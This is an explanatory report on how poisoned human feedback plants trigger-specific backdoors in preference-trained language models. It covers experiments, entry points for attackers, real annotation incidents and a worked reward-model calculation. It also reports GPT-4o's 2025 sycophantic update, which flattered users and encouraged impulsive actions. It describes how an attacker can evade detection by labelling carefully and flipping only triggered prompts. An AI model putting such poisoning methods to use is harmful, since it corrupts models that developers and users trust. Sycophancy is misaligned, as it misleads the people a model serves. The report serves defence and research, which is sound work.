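# Poisoned human feedback in language-model training: how it creates prompt-specific failures and how to defend against it

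## How preference training works and what poisoned feedback does to it

Preference training is a stage in building a chat model. A developer takes a language model that has learned to continue text, shows people several of its answers to the same prompt, asks which they prefer, and adjusts the model to give more answers like the ones they chose. The best-known version is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Human feedback is poisoned when someone deliberately corrupts part of it. A model trained on poisoned feedback can learn to behave well on nearly every prompt but badly on prompts with one particular feature, so a developer who tests it on ordinary prompts sees nothing wrong.

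We can most easily see how a few bad judgements can have that effect by following a single judgement through training. This takes only a little mathematics.

### From the annotator's screen to the policy

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) is one of the fullest public descriptions of the process. It explains how OpenAI turned its GPT-3 model into InstructGPT, and OpenAI then followed that recipe for ChatGPT. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through the freelance site Upwork and the data company Scale AI, choosing them with a screening test. People who compare or rate answers for training, as these contractors did, are called annotators.

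In the first step, called supervised fine-tuning, OpenAI trained GPT-3 to imitate good answers that the annotators had written for about 13,000 prompts. The resulting model produces the answers that annotators judge next.

An annotator then sees a prompt with between four and nine answers and ranks them. Each pair of answers in the ranking becomes one comparison, which consists of the prompt, the two answers and a label showing which one the annotator preferred. Four answers give 6 comparisons and nine give 36, so one person's view of one prompt can enter the data many times. OpenAI collected rankings on about 33,000 prompts and used them to train a reward model, a second model that scores any answer and is meant to predict what annotators would prefer. In the last step, the language model, now called the policy, answered about 31,000 prompts with no human labels. The reward model scored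 the answers in the annotators' place, and training pushed the policy towards higher scores.

Some developers reuse the preferred answers from the comparisons as examples for supervised fine-tuning. A wrong label then does harm twice, because it also puts the worse answer among the texts that the model learns to imitate.

### The reward model

To learn scores from choices, the developer needs a rule that connects the two. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, also use. It comes to this:

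$$P(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_2 \mid x) = \frac{\exp(s_1)}{\exp(s_1) + \exp(s_2)} = \sigma(s_1 - s_2)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_1$ and $y_2$ are the two answers, and the left side is the probability that an annotator prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$. The symbols $s_1$ and $s_2$ are the answers' scores, which nobody observes but which are assumed to underlie the annotators' choices. The function $\exp$ is the exponential, and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The probability depends only on the gap between the scores. If the scores are equal, annotators prefer each answer half the time. They prefer the higher-scoring answer 73% of the time when the gap is 1, and 95% of the time when it is 3.

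The reward model $r_\phi$, where $\phi$ stands for its adjustable parameters, is an attempt to recover those hidden scores. Training makes this loss as small as possible:

$$\text{loss}(\phi) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{(x,y_w,y_l)\in\mathcal{D}} \log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)$$

Here $\mathcal{D}$ is the set of comparisons, $N$ is their number, $y_w$ is the preferred answer (the winner) and $y_l$ is the rejected one (the loser). The loss is an average over all comparisons, and it falls when winners score above losers. It doesn't depend on who supplied a label or why. A label flip is a corruption that only swaps $y_w$ and $y_l$, so training favors the worse answer as strongly as it would have favored the better one.

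### PPO and the KL penalty

The policy trains against the reward model, usually by proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement-learning method that changes the policy in small steps. The objective is

$$\max_{\pi_\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D},\, y\sim\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathbb{D}_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big]$$

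Here $\pi_\theta$ is the policy with parameters $\theta$, and $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that it gives answer $y$ to prompt $x$. The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ means an average, and the first term is the average score of the policy's own answers. The second term is the KL penalty. It compares the policy with $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, a frozen copy of the model after supervised fine-tuning, by averaging $\log(\pi_\theta(y\mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x))$ over the policy's own answers. This average is zero if the two models behave identically and grows as they diverge. The number $\beta$ sets how heavily it counts against the score.

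The penalty is needed because reward models are reliable only on text similar to their training data. Rafailov and colleagues explain that without the penalty, the policy can drift toward text for which the scores are unreliable, or collapse into repeating a single high-scoring answer.

It would be natural to hope that the penalty also protects against poisoned feedback. The best possible policy under this objective has a known form, and it gives only limited support to that hope:

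$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{1}{\beta}\,r_\phi(x,y)\Big)$$

$Z(x)$ only makes the probabilities for each prompt add up to one. With $\beta$ at 0.1, an answer that scores 0.3 above another becomes about twenty times likelier, relative to that other answer, than it was in the reference model. The formula applies to each prompt separately, so if a corrupted reward model scores the harmful answer highest for some prompts, the best policy shifts towards harm on those prompts by the same rule that improves it everywhere else. A larger $\beta$ makes both shifts smaller. In *Is Poisoning a Real Threat to LLM Alignment?*, Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) found that the lower they set $\beta$ in Llama 2 7B, a small model from 2023, the more strongly the poisoned behaviour took hold, though the penalty takes another form in the method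 they used.

### DPO, which skips the reward model

That method is direct preference optimization (DPO). Rafailov and colleagues took the formula for the best policy and solved it for the reward:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta\log Z(x)$$

$Z(x)$ is far too expensive to calculate, since it sums over every possible answer. But the Bradley-Terry probability needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, and in the difference $Z(x)$ cancels. What remains is a loss that contains no separate reward model:

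$$\text{loss}(\theta) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{(x,y_w,y_l)\in\mathcal{D}} \log \sigma\Big(\beta\,\big[\rho_\theta(x,y_w) - \rho_\theta(x,y_l)\big]\Big)$$

Here $\rho_\theta(x,y)$ is the log-ratio of an answer, the logarithm of its probability under the policy divided by its probability under the reference model. It is positive if the policy is more likely than the reference model to give that answer.

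The DPO loss has the same form as the reward-model loss, but it replaces the reward model's scores with the policy's probabilities relative to the reference model's. Each step makes preferred answers more likely and rejected answers less likely. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) points out that the KL penalty is still implicit in $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ and $\beta$.

Under PPO, a poisoned comparison affects the policy indirectly. It changes the reward model, which then scores answers that the policy writes. The attacker neither writes nor labels those answers. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) explains that DPO trains the policy directly on the preference data. A corrupted label and the text of both answers therefore affect the policy without a separate reward model in between.

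### Three ways for comparisons to be wrong

*Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines* (Biggio, Nelson and Laskov, 2012) describes poisoning as an attack that injects specially crafted points into training data. It adds that an attacker usually cannot reach an existing training database but may well be able to supply new data. A hired annotator is in that position. In preference training, a poisoned comparison is one whose prompt, answers or label were deliberately corrupted, and the poisoning rate is the share of all comparisons that are poisoned. A backdoor is a learned failure that appears only when the prompt has a certain feature, called the trigger. The trigger may be a string of characters, a topic, a tone or a date.

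Most wrong labels are unintentional. These wrong or inconsistent labels are called label noise, and they are common. OpenAI's annotators for InstructGPT had passed a screening test, had detailed instructions and could ask the researchers questions in a shared chat room, but they still agreed with one another only 72.6% of the time. Some of the disagreement comes from differences in taste, and some from error. In *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023) list causes of error such as haste, fading attention and payment per item, which rewards cutting corners. They also warn that annotators' mistakes can go in the same direction, in which case collecting more labels does not average them out.

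An attacker can corrupt training data to make a model worse across the board, as Biggio and colleagues set out to do. They trained a support vector machine, a widely used classifier at the time, on 100 images to tell two handwritten digits apart. In the runs they showed, adding one crafted image raised the error rate from 2–5% to 15–20%. Anyone who tests the classifier on ordinary digits will see this damage.

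Corruption that shows only on some prompts works differently, and the reward-model loss explains why it can succeed with so few comparisons. If 5% of the labels are flipped at random, each kind of prompt has about 95 honest labels for every 5 wrong ones. If the honest labels would otherwise all agree, the loss is smallest when the better answer scores higher by $\log(0.95/0.05)$, or about 2.9. Perfect agreement would keep pushing this gap higher. The flipped labels limit it, but the better answer still scores higher as long as fewer than half the labels are wrong. If the same 5% are instead concentrated on prompts that share a feature absent from honest annotators' prompts, every label on those prompts is wrong. The loss is then smallest when the order reverses on those prompts and stays correct everywhere else, so training pushes a reward model that can recognise the feature towards exactly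 that behaviour.

This calculation simplifies real models by treating each kind of prompt as if the model learned it separately, but experiments point the same way. Pathmanathan and colleagues compared label flips with and without a trigger in Mistral 7B, another small model from 2023. Randomly placed flips with a trigger did markedly more damage, even though the researchers had chosen the flips without a trigger for their influence on training.

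### Why ordinary tests miss the conditional failure

A test can only find failures on the prompts it contains. If the trigger occurs in one prompt out of 10,000, a test of 2,000 ordinary prompts has less than a one-in-five chance of including it. If the trigger does appear, the result is one bad answer that looks like any other mistake.

Evidence that tests on clean data can miss backdoors is older than chat models. *BadNets* (2017) describes backdoors in classifiers of handwritten digits, triggered by a small mark in the image. On clean images, the corrupted classifiers' error rate was at most 0.17% higher than a normal classifier's, and sometimes slightly lower. In *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* (2023), Rando and Tramèr found the same pattern in reward models built on Llama 2, which maintained their accuracy on the original test comparisons even when 10% of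 the training data was poisoned.

Preference training also makes poisoning hard to detect. Developers commonly check a reward model on comparisons held back from training. If those come from the same annotators, they contain the same poison, and a reward model that has learned the backdoor is scored as correct on the corrupted comparisons. A few per cent of poisoned labels also do not stand out against honest disagreement among annotators. The InstructGPT reward models matched the choices of their own training annotators about 72% of the time, so more than a quarter of the labels differed from the models' predictions even without tampering.

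Having new annotators evaluate the model helps with part of this problem, because they can't be judging the results of their own corrupted feedback. OpenAI's main annotators both produced the training comparisons for InstructGPT and judged the finished models, but the company also used a second group of judges who had supplied no training data. New annotators will still miss a backdoor if none of the evaluation prompts contain the trigger.

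### How the worry reached human feedback

For a decade after Biggio and colleagues' work, research on poisoning dealt mostly with classifiers. In April 2023, Shi, Liu and colleagues, in *BadGPT*, presented what they called the first backdoor attack on reinforcement learning for language models. They corrupted a tenth of the preference data for a small reward model, then used it to train GPT-2, already an old model by then, to judge whether film reviews were positive. GPT-2's accuracy without the trigger was 92.64%, compared with 93.76% after clean training, and the attack succeeded 98% of the time when the trigger was present.

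The experiment was small and used a task with two possible outputs. It also assumed that the attacker was a company or person who distributes a ready-made model and controls all of its training, so we can infer little from the result about what one annotator among many could do. Casper and colleagues raised that question in their July 2023 survey of problems with RLHF. They pointed out that annotators in some projects talked with the model about whatever they liked, which would let a malicious one introduce a trigger phrase and prefer harmful behaviour whenever it appeared. They wrote that the feasibility of this remained unclear, but they classed it among the problems that better methods could solve within RLHF rather than among its fundamental limits. Later that year, Rando and Tramèr ran the first experiment with a universal backdoor, which is meant to work on any prompt.

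### How much training still rests on people's comparisons

All of this still matters because developers have moved only part of the work away from human judgement. For code, a program can check whether the answer runs, so the reward needs no annotator, though someone can tamper with automatic checks too. Most other work has no such check. 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a long Chinese report on the people who do this work, says AI companies responded by paying professionals billions of dollars in total to write rubrics, which are detailed lists of criteria for a good answer. Mercor, one of the firms that recruit these professionals, says about 30,000 of them work on its platform each week.

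The business is growing. *This doctor is training AI to do her job* (Gold, 2026) reports an analyst's estimate of at least 17 billion dollars for the whole sector, and describes Mercor's experts grading answers against rubrics they had written with colleagues. Mercor took in 614 million dollars in the first half of 2026, 70% more than a year before, according to a report by The Information cited in *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”* (茄子, 2026). About 91% of it came from companies that build foundation models, the large general models underneath products such as ChatGPT. The same article mentions researchers who expect simulated software environments to replace human feedback in some areas, and Mercor has bought a company that designs them.

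So people's judgement remains a large input. It is harder to tell how much of it consists of comparisons, because these figures combine comparing answers, grading them, and writing prompts and rubrics. Simple comparisons between two answers have probably become less important since InstructGPT, although paid human judgement as a whole probably has not.

Some new methods, in which one language model writes a rubric and another applies it, also rely on comparisons, though this is easy to overlook. *RUBRIC-ARROW* (2026) trains both models on pairwise preference data, and rewards a rubric when its scores put the two answers in the order that people chose. *Evolving Support Priorities in Empathetic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) does much the same for a model that writes rubrics for emotional-support conversations. A flipped label in that data rewards a rubric for favouring the worse answer, and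 the rubric is then used to grade answers that no annotator saw.

Other methods compute the reward without annotators. In the training runs for *Many Voices, One Reward* (2026), GPT-4o writes the rubrics and an open model from OpenAI does the grading. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) trains its grading model on the median score from several frontier models, plus criteria that a program can check. A dishonest annotator cannot directly influence either reward, but the developer relies on the models that do the grading and on whatever feedback was used to train them.

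## Identifying who could corrupt the feedback

Annotators are the most obvious people who could corrupt a comparison, but others can also do so before training. They include the staffing company that recruits the annotators and passes on their work, and the users of a chat product, who write prompts and rate the answers. Some developers download comparisons that strangers have published or train their models on someone else's platform, and many now let another language model do part of the labelling. The harm each of these parties could do depends largely on which parts of a comparison they control.

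Whoever controls the label decides which answer training favours, and an attacker who controls the prompt can create the trigger. Control of the answers matters because an attacker without it can only choose among the answers the model writes, and so cannot reward a false claim that the model never makes.

| Entry point | Controls the prompt? | Controls the answers? | Controls the label? | Conditional failure this allows |
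|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annotators who write prompts and label answers | Yes | Only by influencing them through the prompt | Yes | Bad answers whenever a trigger of the annotator's own invention appears, if the model sometimes gives such answers already |
| Annotators who only label | No | No | Yes | Worse answers on a topic or tone that already occurs in the prompts they receive |
| Labelling vendors | Often | Sometimes, if they store and deliver whole comparisons | Yes | Failures on an invented trigger or an existing topic, with the changes spread over many annotators' accounts |
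| End users who rate answers | Yes | Only by influencing them through the prompt | Yes, in their own conversations | A false claim or unsafe habit that appears when other users ask about the same subject |
| Publishers of open preference datasets | Yes | Yes | Yes | Almost any trigger paired with almost any answer, in every model trained on the dataset |
| Hosted training platforms | Yes | Yes | Yes, and the training itself | Failures on a chosen subject, for chosen customers |
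| AI raters | No | No | Yes | Wrong labels wherever a prompt or answer contains the trigger of a backdoor in the rater |

A dishonest annotator is far more dangerous if they also write prompts. Suppose one person supplies 1% of all labels and the developer assigns the work at random. If they only label, they will see about 1% of the comparisons on any topic, and other annotators' labels will outweigh theirs. But an annotator who also writes prompts can invent a trigger that nobody else uses and supply every label on the prompts that contain it. In their backdoor experiments, Rando and Tramèr assumed that the malicious annotator could do both.

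But developers sometimes hire specialists for specialist subjects instead of assigning work at random. If a project has only three cardiologists, one of them may label a third or more of the comparisons about heart drugs. Two working together could reverse the preference on that subject without writing any prompts.

In some projects, different people write the prompts and score the replies. International Business Times' *OpenAI Contractors Fired for Using AI on ChatGPT Training Work*, which summarises reporting by the technology site 404 Media, describes one such OpenAI project, called Lily, in which contractors read real users' ChatGPT conversations and score the replies. To control both the prompt and the score, an attacker would have to get a prepared conversation in front of an accomplice, which is hard to arrange in a product with so many users.

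A developer that uses vendors may not know who handled its data. *How AI's Labor Supply Chains Fail Workers* (Arends, 2026) cites a count by SOMO, a Dutch research centre, of almost 500 companies that collect and label data for AI. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia together use at least 30 intermediaries. Some of these employ their workers, while others pay independent contractors by the task, and contracts may pass through further subsidiaries in other countries. Someone inside one of these companies who can edit finished work could change labels under hundreds of workers' names, so a developer looking for one suspicious annotator would not find one.

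### What users can do with ratings alone

Chat products let anyone mark an answer as good or bad, and developers use some of those marks in training. A single malicious user might achieve little this way, because they can't write the answers and everyone else's ratings dilute theirs.

*LLM Misalignment via Adversarial RLHF Platforms* (Entezami and Naseh, 2025) describes a 2024 experiment by Chen and colleagues in which the attackers were regular users who could only talk to the model. These users put trigger words into their prompts and so influenced the reward model through the preference data collected from their conversations.

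Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) went further in *LLM Hypnosis* and asked whether users could teach a model new falsehoods. The researchers, most of them at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), let their simulated attacker control the prompt and the rating, while the model wrote every answer. They worked mainly with Zephyr-7B-beta, a small open model, and mixed the attacker's ratings with ordinary preference data. They trained with Kahneman-Tversky optimization (KTO), a relative of DPO. KTO learns from single answers marked good or bad, so it suits thumbs-up and thumbs-down data, which rarely come in pairs.

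The researchers first established an upper bound by giving the attacker direct access to the training data, which let the attacker insert finished examples, including the text of the answer. They then removed this access. Each result below gives the share of tests in which the model produced or chose what the attacker wanted, using a training set of 2,000 examples, 10% of them poisoned.

| What the attacker promoted | Access | Multiple-choice questions | Open questions |
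|---|---|---|---|
| False claim | Direct access to the data | 97% | 93% |
| False claim about an invented animal | Ordinary user | 51% or 65%, depending on the prompts used; 5% before | The model kept to its earlier answers |
| False financial news | Ordinary user | 80.7%; 34% without poisoning | The model kept to its earlier answers |
| Insecure computer code | Ordinary user | 53% | 60% |

The multiple-choice results overstate what an ordinary user achieved. The questions about the animal offered two options, so a model that picks the false one 51% of the time, a large increase from 5%, is choosing each about equally often. Few people ask a chatbot to choose between two statements. They ask open questions, and there the two false claims had no visible effect, even when the researchers raised the amount of data to 5,000 examples and the poisoned share to 40%. In a preliminary run with 10,000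 examples, half of them poisoned, the false claim appeared in only 16% of open answers, even though an attacker who supplies half of all the feedback has more or less taken over the training.

With insecure code, however, only 200 poisoned examples led the model to leave out a safeguard against intercepted connections in 60% of its open answers. Hillel and colleagues suggest that it is harder to make a model contradict facts it has learned than to shift it between behaviors it already shows. Small models already write both secure and insecure code, so the ratings only had to make the insecure version more likely. If that explanation holds, a developer should worry less about users who invent facts and more about users who reward bad practice. Insecure code is also harder to notice than invented facts, because the program runs just as well.

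Diluting the poisoned data with ordinary feedback gave the model limited protection. In the test with financial news, 100 poisoned examples were enough for a measurable effect, and the attack still succeeded in 73% of multiple-choice questions after the researchers added 10,000 ordinary examples. They think ordinary feedback does little to cancel the attacker's because it mostly concerns other subjects. The model's general ability hardly changed. When the attacker had direct access to the data, the model scored 63.2% on a short general-knowledge test before training and 62.9% afterwards.

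The evidence has weak points. When the researchers replaced KTO with DPO, they reported an effect of 11% for multiple-choice questions and 5% for open ones. They call this comparable with the KTO results, but it looks much smaller. They also trained only small open models on a handful of topics, and acknowledge that commercial developers may have safeguards they could not test. The study is good evidence that ratings from unprivileged users can change what a model does, but it doesn't show how many ratings an attacker would need to change a commercial product.

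### Datasets and training platforms from outside

Unlike ordinary users, the publisher of an open preference dataset has direct access to the data. The 97% and 93% results from the upper-bound experiment are therefore a fair first guess at what a malicious publisher could do to a small model if the developer trains on the data without checking it.

Other researchers have tested attacks that need this kind of control. According to Entezami and Naseh, Baumgärtner and colleagues (2024) inserted corrupted comparisons that taught the reward model to favour text containing certain keywords. The resulting language model wrote with the attacker's chosen sentiment whenever a prompt contained those keywords. Entezami and Naseh object that many poisoning studies give the attacker access to the whole dataset, which may be unrealistic. That objection is reasonable if the attacker is one annotator among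 thousands, but it doesn't apply to the dataset's publisher, who has that access by definition.

Their own study considers the operator of a training platform, who also sees the whole dataset. Many organisations want to adjust a model to their own preferences but lack the expertise to run reinforcement learning. They can upload their comparisons to a service or use a ready-made software library. TRL, one such open-source library, has more than 8 million downloads. An attacker could build a malicious platform or tamper with an existing tool, and so corrupt the feedback even when the customer supplies honest data.

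Entezami and Naseh imagined a customer who wants a model to produce less hate speech. They took 6,192 comparisons from HH-RLHF, a public dataset, and about a quarter of these contained hate speech. In separate runs, a simulated training platform flipped the labels on 25%, 50%, 75% or all of the hate-speech comparisons, poisoning between about 6% and 25% of the 6,192 comparisons. The platform then trained a reward model on the resulting data and used PPO to train the policy against that reward model.

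The damage to the reward models was hard to see in their overall accuracy. A reward model built on the small language model DistilBERT matched people's choices on 65.7% of test comparisons after clean training, 63.7% after the mildest attack, and 59.1% after the full attack, in which the platform flipped every label on hate speech. The full attack lowered the accuracy of a reward model built on GPT-2 by only about three percentage points. But the corrupted reward models tended to score text related to hate speech higher than the clean ones did.

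The attacks also changed the finished policies. The researchers trained three sizes of GPT-2 and scored their answers with the clean reward model. Scores tended to drop when training had used a corrupted reward model, and even the mildest attack made a difference, but the drop did not follow a consistent pattern across the three sizes.

We shouldn't read too much into the size of these effects. The largest policy had 762 million parameters and came from a 2019 model family. The clean reward model used to measure the effects disagreed with people about a third of the time, and no human judges checked the answers. The researchers also drew their test prompts from a collection they had assembled around hate speech, so they did not establish that the policies behaved normally on prompts outside it.

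The study does establish that an attack on the platform can use the subject itself as the trigger instead of an invented one, with only genuine prompts and answers in the dataset. The operator can also avoid interfering with customers who have other aims. Their models will come out as expected, which will earn the platform a good reputation.

### AI raters

A language model that compares or scores answers in place of a person controls only the labels, but it may supply nearly all of them in a project, which no single annotator could do. The attacker is whoever tampered with the model, for example by poisoning the data used to train it as a rater.

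*BadJudge* (Tong, Wang and colleagues, 2025) demonstrated backdoors in models that act as judges. Poisoning 1% of a judge's training data with a trigger of a single token, the small unit of text that language models process, tripled the score that the attacker's model received. With 10% of the data poisoned, judges that screen for toxic content passed toxic prompts as harmless 89% of the time, and judges that rank documents for a search system put the poisoned document first 97% of the time. Merging models, which combines the parameters of several models into one, reduced the attack's success to almost nothing.

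These judges evaluated finished systems and did not label training data. The attacker also controlled both the judge and the model under evaluation, so they could ensure that the model's answers contained the trigger. Someone who had compromised only the rater in a training pipeline would have a harder time. If the trigger were a rare token in the answer, the policy might never produce it during training and so never receive the false reward. If the policy did produce it, training would push the token into answers of every kind, and testers would probably notice. To create a failure that stays hidden, the rater's trigger would have to be something in the prompt, such as a topic. The rater would then mislabel comparisons on that topic and judge the others correctly, as a dishonest specialist might.

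That is an inference from how preference training works, and the experiment did not test it. But it gives developers a reason to ask how a rater was trained before using it to rate a whole dataset, especially if the rater came from outside.

### What has gone wrong in real annotation work

All of these attackers existed only in experiments. Real annotation projects have also had many problems, and it helps to separate them into accidents, where nobody meant harm; fraud, where workers broke the rules to get paid; and attacks, where someone set out to break in or do damage.

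The best-documented fraud concerns Scale AI, which had supplied some of OpenAI's annotators for InstructGPT. Landymore's *The AI Company Zuckerberg Just Poured $14 Billion Into* summarises reporting by the business magazine Inc., which obtained internal Scale AI documents. According to the documents, a programme meant to provide Google with subject experts filled with spam between March 2023 and April 2024. Contributors submitted gibberish, false information and reasoning written by ChatGPT, and many were still paid. A former manager said that nobody checked backgrounds or degrees, and that the company once assigned 800 spammers to the manager's team. Some spammers whom Scale AI caught returned by hiding their location with a virtual private network. Scale AI called the story inaccurate and said that it had removed spam before anything reached customers.

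If Scale AI is right about that last point, the worst of the spam never reached Google's models. The episode is still relevant to poisoning because an attacker would need an account, access to the tasks and a way back in after removal, all of which the spammers had.

More recent fraud involves annotators who let a chatbot do their work. Cox (2026) reported in *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* that several of OpenAI's contractors had lost their jobs over it. According to International Business Times, some of these projects involve more than 10,000 people, and one worker said that colleagues used AI "all the time". Mercor, which supplies some of the contractors, said that its contracts forbid this and that it removes anyone it catches. Neither company has published a count, so we have only workers' impressions of how common the practice is.

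Many annotators may consult the same few chatbots, whose labels may well be better than a tired person's. The annotators will then make similar mistakes, and their agreement will look like a sign of quality. The developer is also relying on an AI rater without knowing it. If that chatbot has a backdoor or a strong bias, the effect reaches the training data through annotators who seem unconnected.

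One contractor in the same report, who had trained models for several companies, described either choosing at random or deliberately picking the worst answer, and said "it does feel like I'm getting paid to make AI worse". The random choices are fraud. A random choice between two answers is wrong about half the time, so if a tenth of all labels were random, about a twentieth would be wrong. The deliberate choices are a small attack and exactly fit the definition of a poisoned comparison, but they don't produce a backdoor because they aren't tied to a trigger.

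TechRepublic's *Scale AI Leaks Meta, Google, xAI Confidential Files* reports that Business Insider found 85 Scale AI project documents that anyone with the link could open. They contained instructions, training data and other material from work for Google, Meta and xAI, and some could also be edited. Leaked instructions are mainly a confidentiality problem, but editable ones offer a way to corrupt feedback that the table leaves out. An outsider who quietly changed the guidance on one topic could get hundreds of honest annotators to prefer the wrong answers, and the annotators would agree with one another because they would all be following the same instructions.

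Mercor was attacked in 2026. A hacking group called TeamPCP planted malicious code in LiteLLM, an open-source library that connects applications to AI services. The code collected login credentials, and although it was removed within hours, Mercor said it was one of thousands of companies affected. Nolan (2026) reports in *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI* that a second group, Lapsus$, then claimed to hold as much as four terabytes of Mercor's data, including source code and database records. Unconfirmed reports suggested that the data included customers' datasets. Meta paused its work with Mercor, according to TechRepublic's *Meta Pauses Work With Mercor After LiteLLM-Linked Data Breach* (2026).

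Nolan describes possible theft and extortion but mentions no altered labels. Still, the break-in makes two of the hypothetical entry points seem more plausible. Someone tampered with a popular open-source AI tool, as Entezami and Naseh had imagined for training libraries, and used it to get into a company that handles feedback for several leading developers. Stolen credentials sometimes let an intruder change records as well as copy them. A customer of a breached vendor would want to know whether the intruder could change records, and whether anyone could compare the current labels with an untouched copy.

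### The sycophancy rollback

The clearest example of feedback changing a widely used model was an accident at OpenAI. On 24 and 25 April 2025, the company released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it sycophantic. The model flattered users and also confirmed their doubts, fed their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's system prompt that Sunday and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about a day.

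OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) traces the problem to several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One added thumbs-up and thumbs-down data from ChatGPT as a further reward signal. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy back, and that user ratings probably amplified the shift because people sometimes favour agreeable answers. OpenAI did not say how much of the effect came from the ratings, and it said the model's memory of past conversations also contributed in some cases.

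Millions of users gave their sincere opinions, and the model became worse without anyone attacking it, in a way that few of those users would have asked for. The failure also didn't depend on a trigger, which is partly why it came to light within days. *LLM Hypnosis* had to leave open whether user ratings enter the reward for deployed commercial models. The rollback showed that they did in at least one case, with enough weight that OpenAI counted them among the likely causes of a serious change in behaviour.

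OpenAI's tests before releasing the update generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but none of the tests OpenAI used to decide on a release measured sycophancy, and it went ahead. These checks missed a change that affected ordinary conversations, so we can't expect similar ones to catch a change that appears only on one topic.

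### Whether anyone has poisoned a deployed model

None of these incidents is a confirmed case of deliberate poisoning in the preference data of a deployed model. The closest is the anonymous contractor's account of picking the worst answers, but it rests on one person's word. International Business Times does not say which models were trained on those labels or whether the vendor discarded the labels first.

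This is less reassuring than it may seem. People discovered the spam because it was gibberish, and the sycophancy because everyone who used ChatGPT could see it. A competent attacker would avoid both mistakes by labeling nearly everything carefully, perhaps more carefully than their colleagues, and mislabeling only the prompts that contain the trigger. The attacker would look like a good annotator to supervisors who are busy removing people who paste in chatbot answers.

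## Working out what corrupted comparisons teach a reward model

Poisoned comparisons can determine what the reward model learns about prompts with a rare trigger, even if honest comparisons outnumber them by hundreds to one, because the honest ones provide almost no information about those prompts.

### A worked example

In this made-up example, a developer has 40,000 comparisons, each between a harmless and a harmful answer. In 200 of them (0.5%), the prompt contains a trigger that no honest annotator uses, and the attacker has always marked the harmful answer as better. In the rest, honest annotators prefer the harmless answer 75% of the time.

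The reward-model loss is smallest when the predicted probability matches the share of labels. For the honest comparisons, that puts the harmless answer ahead by

$$\ln\frac{0.75}{0.25} = \ln 3 \approx 1.10$$

Suppose first that the attacker uses no trigger and flips 0.5% of the labels at random. The share of labels that favour the harmless answer becomes $0.995 \times 0.75 + 0.005 \times 0.25 = 0.7475$, and the gap falls from about 1.099 to $\ln(0.7475/0.2525)$, or about 1.085, which is too small a change to notice.

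Now suppose the attacker puts all 200 bad labels on triggered prompts. Every label on those prompts favours the harmful answer, so the loss keeps falling as that answer's score rises relative to the other's. The reward model's ranking of the two answers reverses, and the gap between their scores grows until training ends.

The 200 poisoned comparisons can do this against 39,800 honest ones because the honest ones don't push the other way overall. During training, each comparison pushes on the gap with a strength equal to the probability that the reward model gave to the answer the annotator rejected. Once the gap on ordinary prompts is 1.10, three quarters of the honest comparisons push it up with a strength of 0.25, and one quarter push it down with a strength of 0.75, so they cancel exactly. Each poisoned comparison pushes the gap down with a strength of 0.75, and nothing cancels that as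 long as the change affects only triggered prompts. If the change spills over onto ordinary prompts, the honest pushes stop cancelling and bring the gap there back to 1.10, which confines the damage to triggered prompts.

The reward model can't produce this reversal by simply giving a bonus to answers that follow a triggered prompt. Both answers follow the same prompt, so both would get the bonus and the gap would stay the same. It has to learn that harmfulness counts the other way when the trigger is present. A toy reward model that can do this is

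$$r(x,y) = h(y)\,\big(b\,t(x) - a\big)$$

Here $h(y)$ is 1 for a harmful answer and 0 for a harmless one, and $t(x)$ is 1 if the prompt contains the trigger and 0 otherwise. The harmless answer's score exceeds the harmful one's by $a$ on ordinary prompts and by $a - b$ on triggered ones. Honest comparisons keep $a$ near 1.10, while poisoned ones raise $b$ until it exceeds $a$ and the harmful answer scores higher on triggered prompts. The formula doesn't include the prompt's subject, so this reversal also applies to subjects that the attacker never poisoned. A real reward model has billions of parameters and may not learn such a simple rule, so experiments are needed to check whether it does.

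Honest comparisons can prevent the reversal if enough of them contain the trigger. With $n$ of these, $0.75n$ labels favour the harmless answer, and they must make up more than half of the triggered total:

$$0.75n > \frac{n + 200}{2}, \quad\text{so}\quad n > 400$$

Even then, recovery is slow. With 100 honest triggered comparisons, the gap is −1.10, compared with +1.10 on ordinary prompts. It reaches zero with 400 and only 0.76 with 2,000.

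More generally, if honest annotators prefer the harmless answer with probability $p$ and the attacker supplies $k$ comparisons, the developer needs more than $k/(2p-1)$ honest comparisons to outweigh them. For the same 200 poisoned comparisons, this threshold is 250 when $p = 0.9$ but 1,000 when $p = 0.6$. An attacker therefore needs fewer poisoned comparisons on subjects where honest annotators disagree more.

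At 75% agreement, the attacker has to supply more than a third of the comparisons that contain the trigger. The poisoning rate for the whole dataset doesn't affect this threshold. With an invented trigger, the attacker supplies all of them, while a cardiologist who handles a third of the comparisons about heart drugs is right at the threshold.

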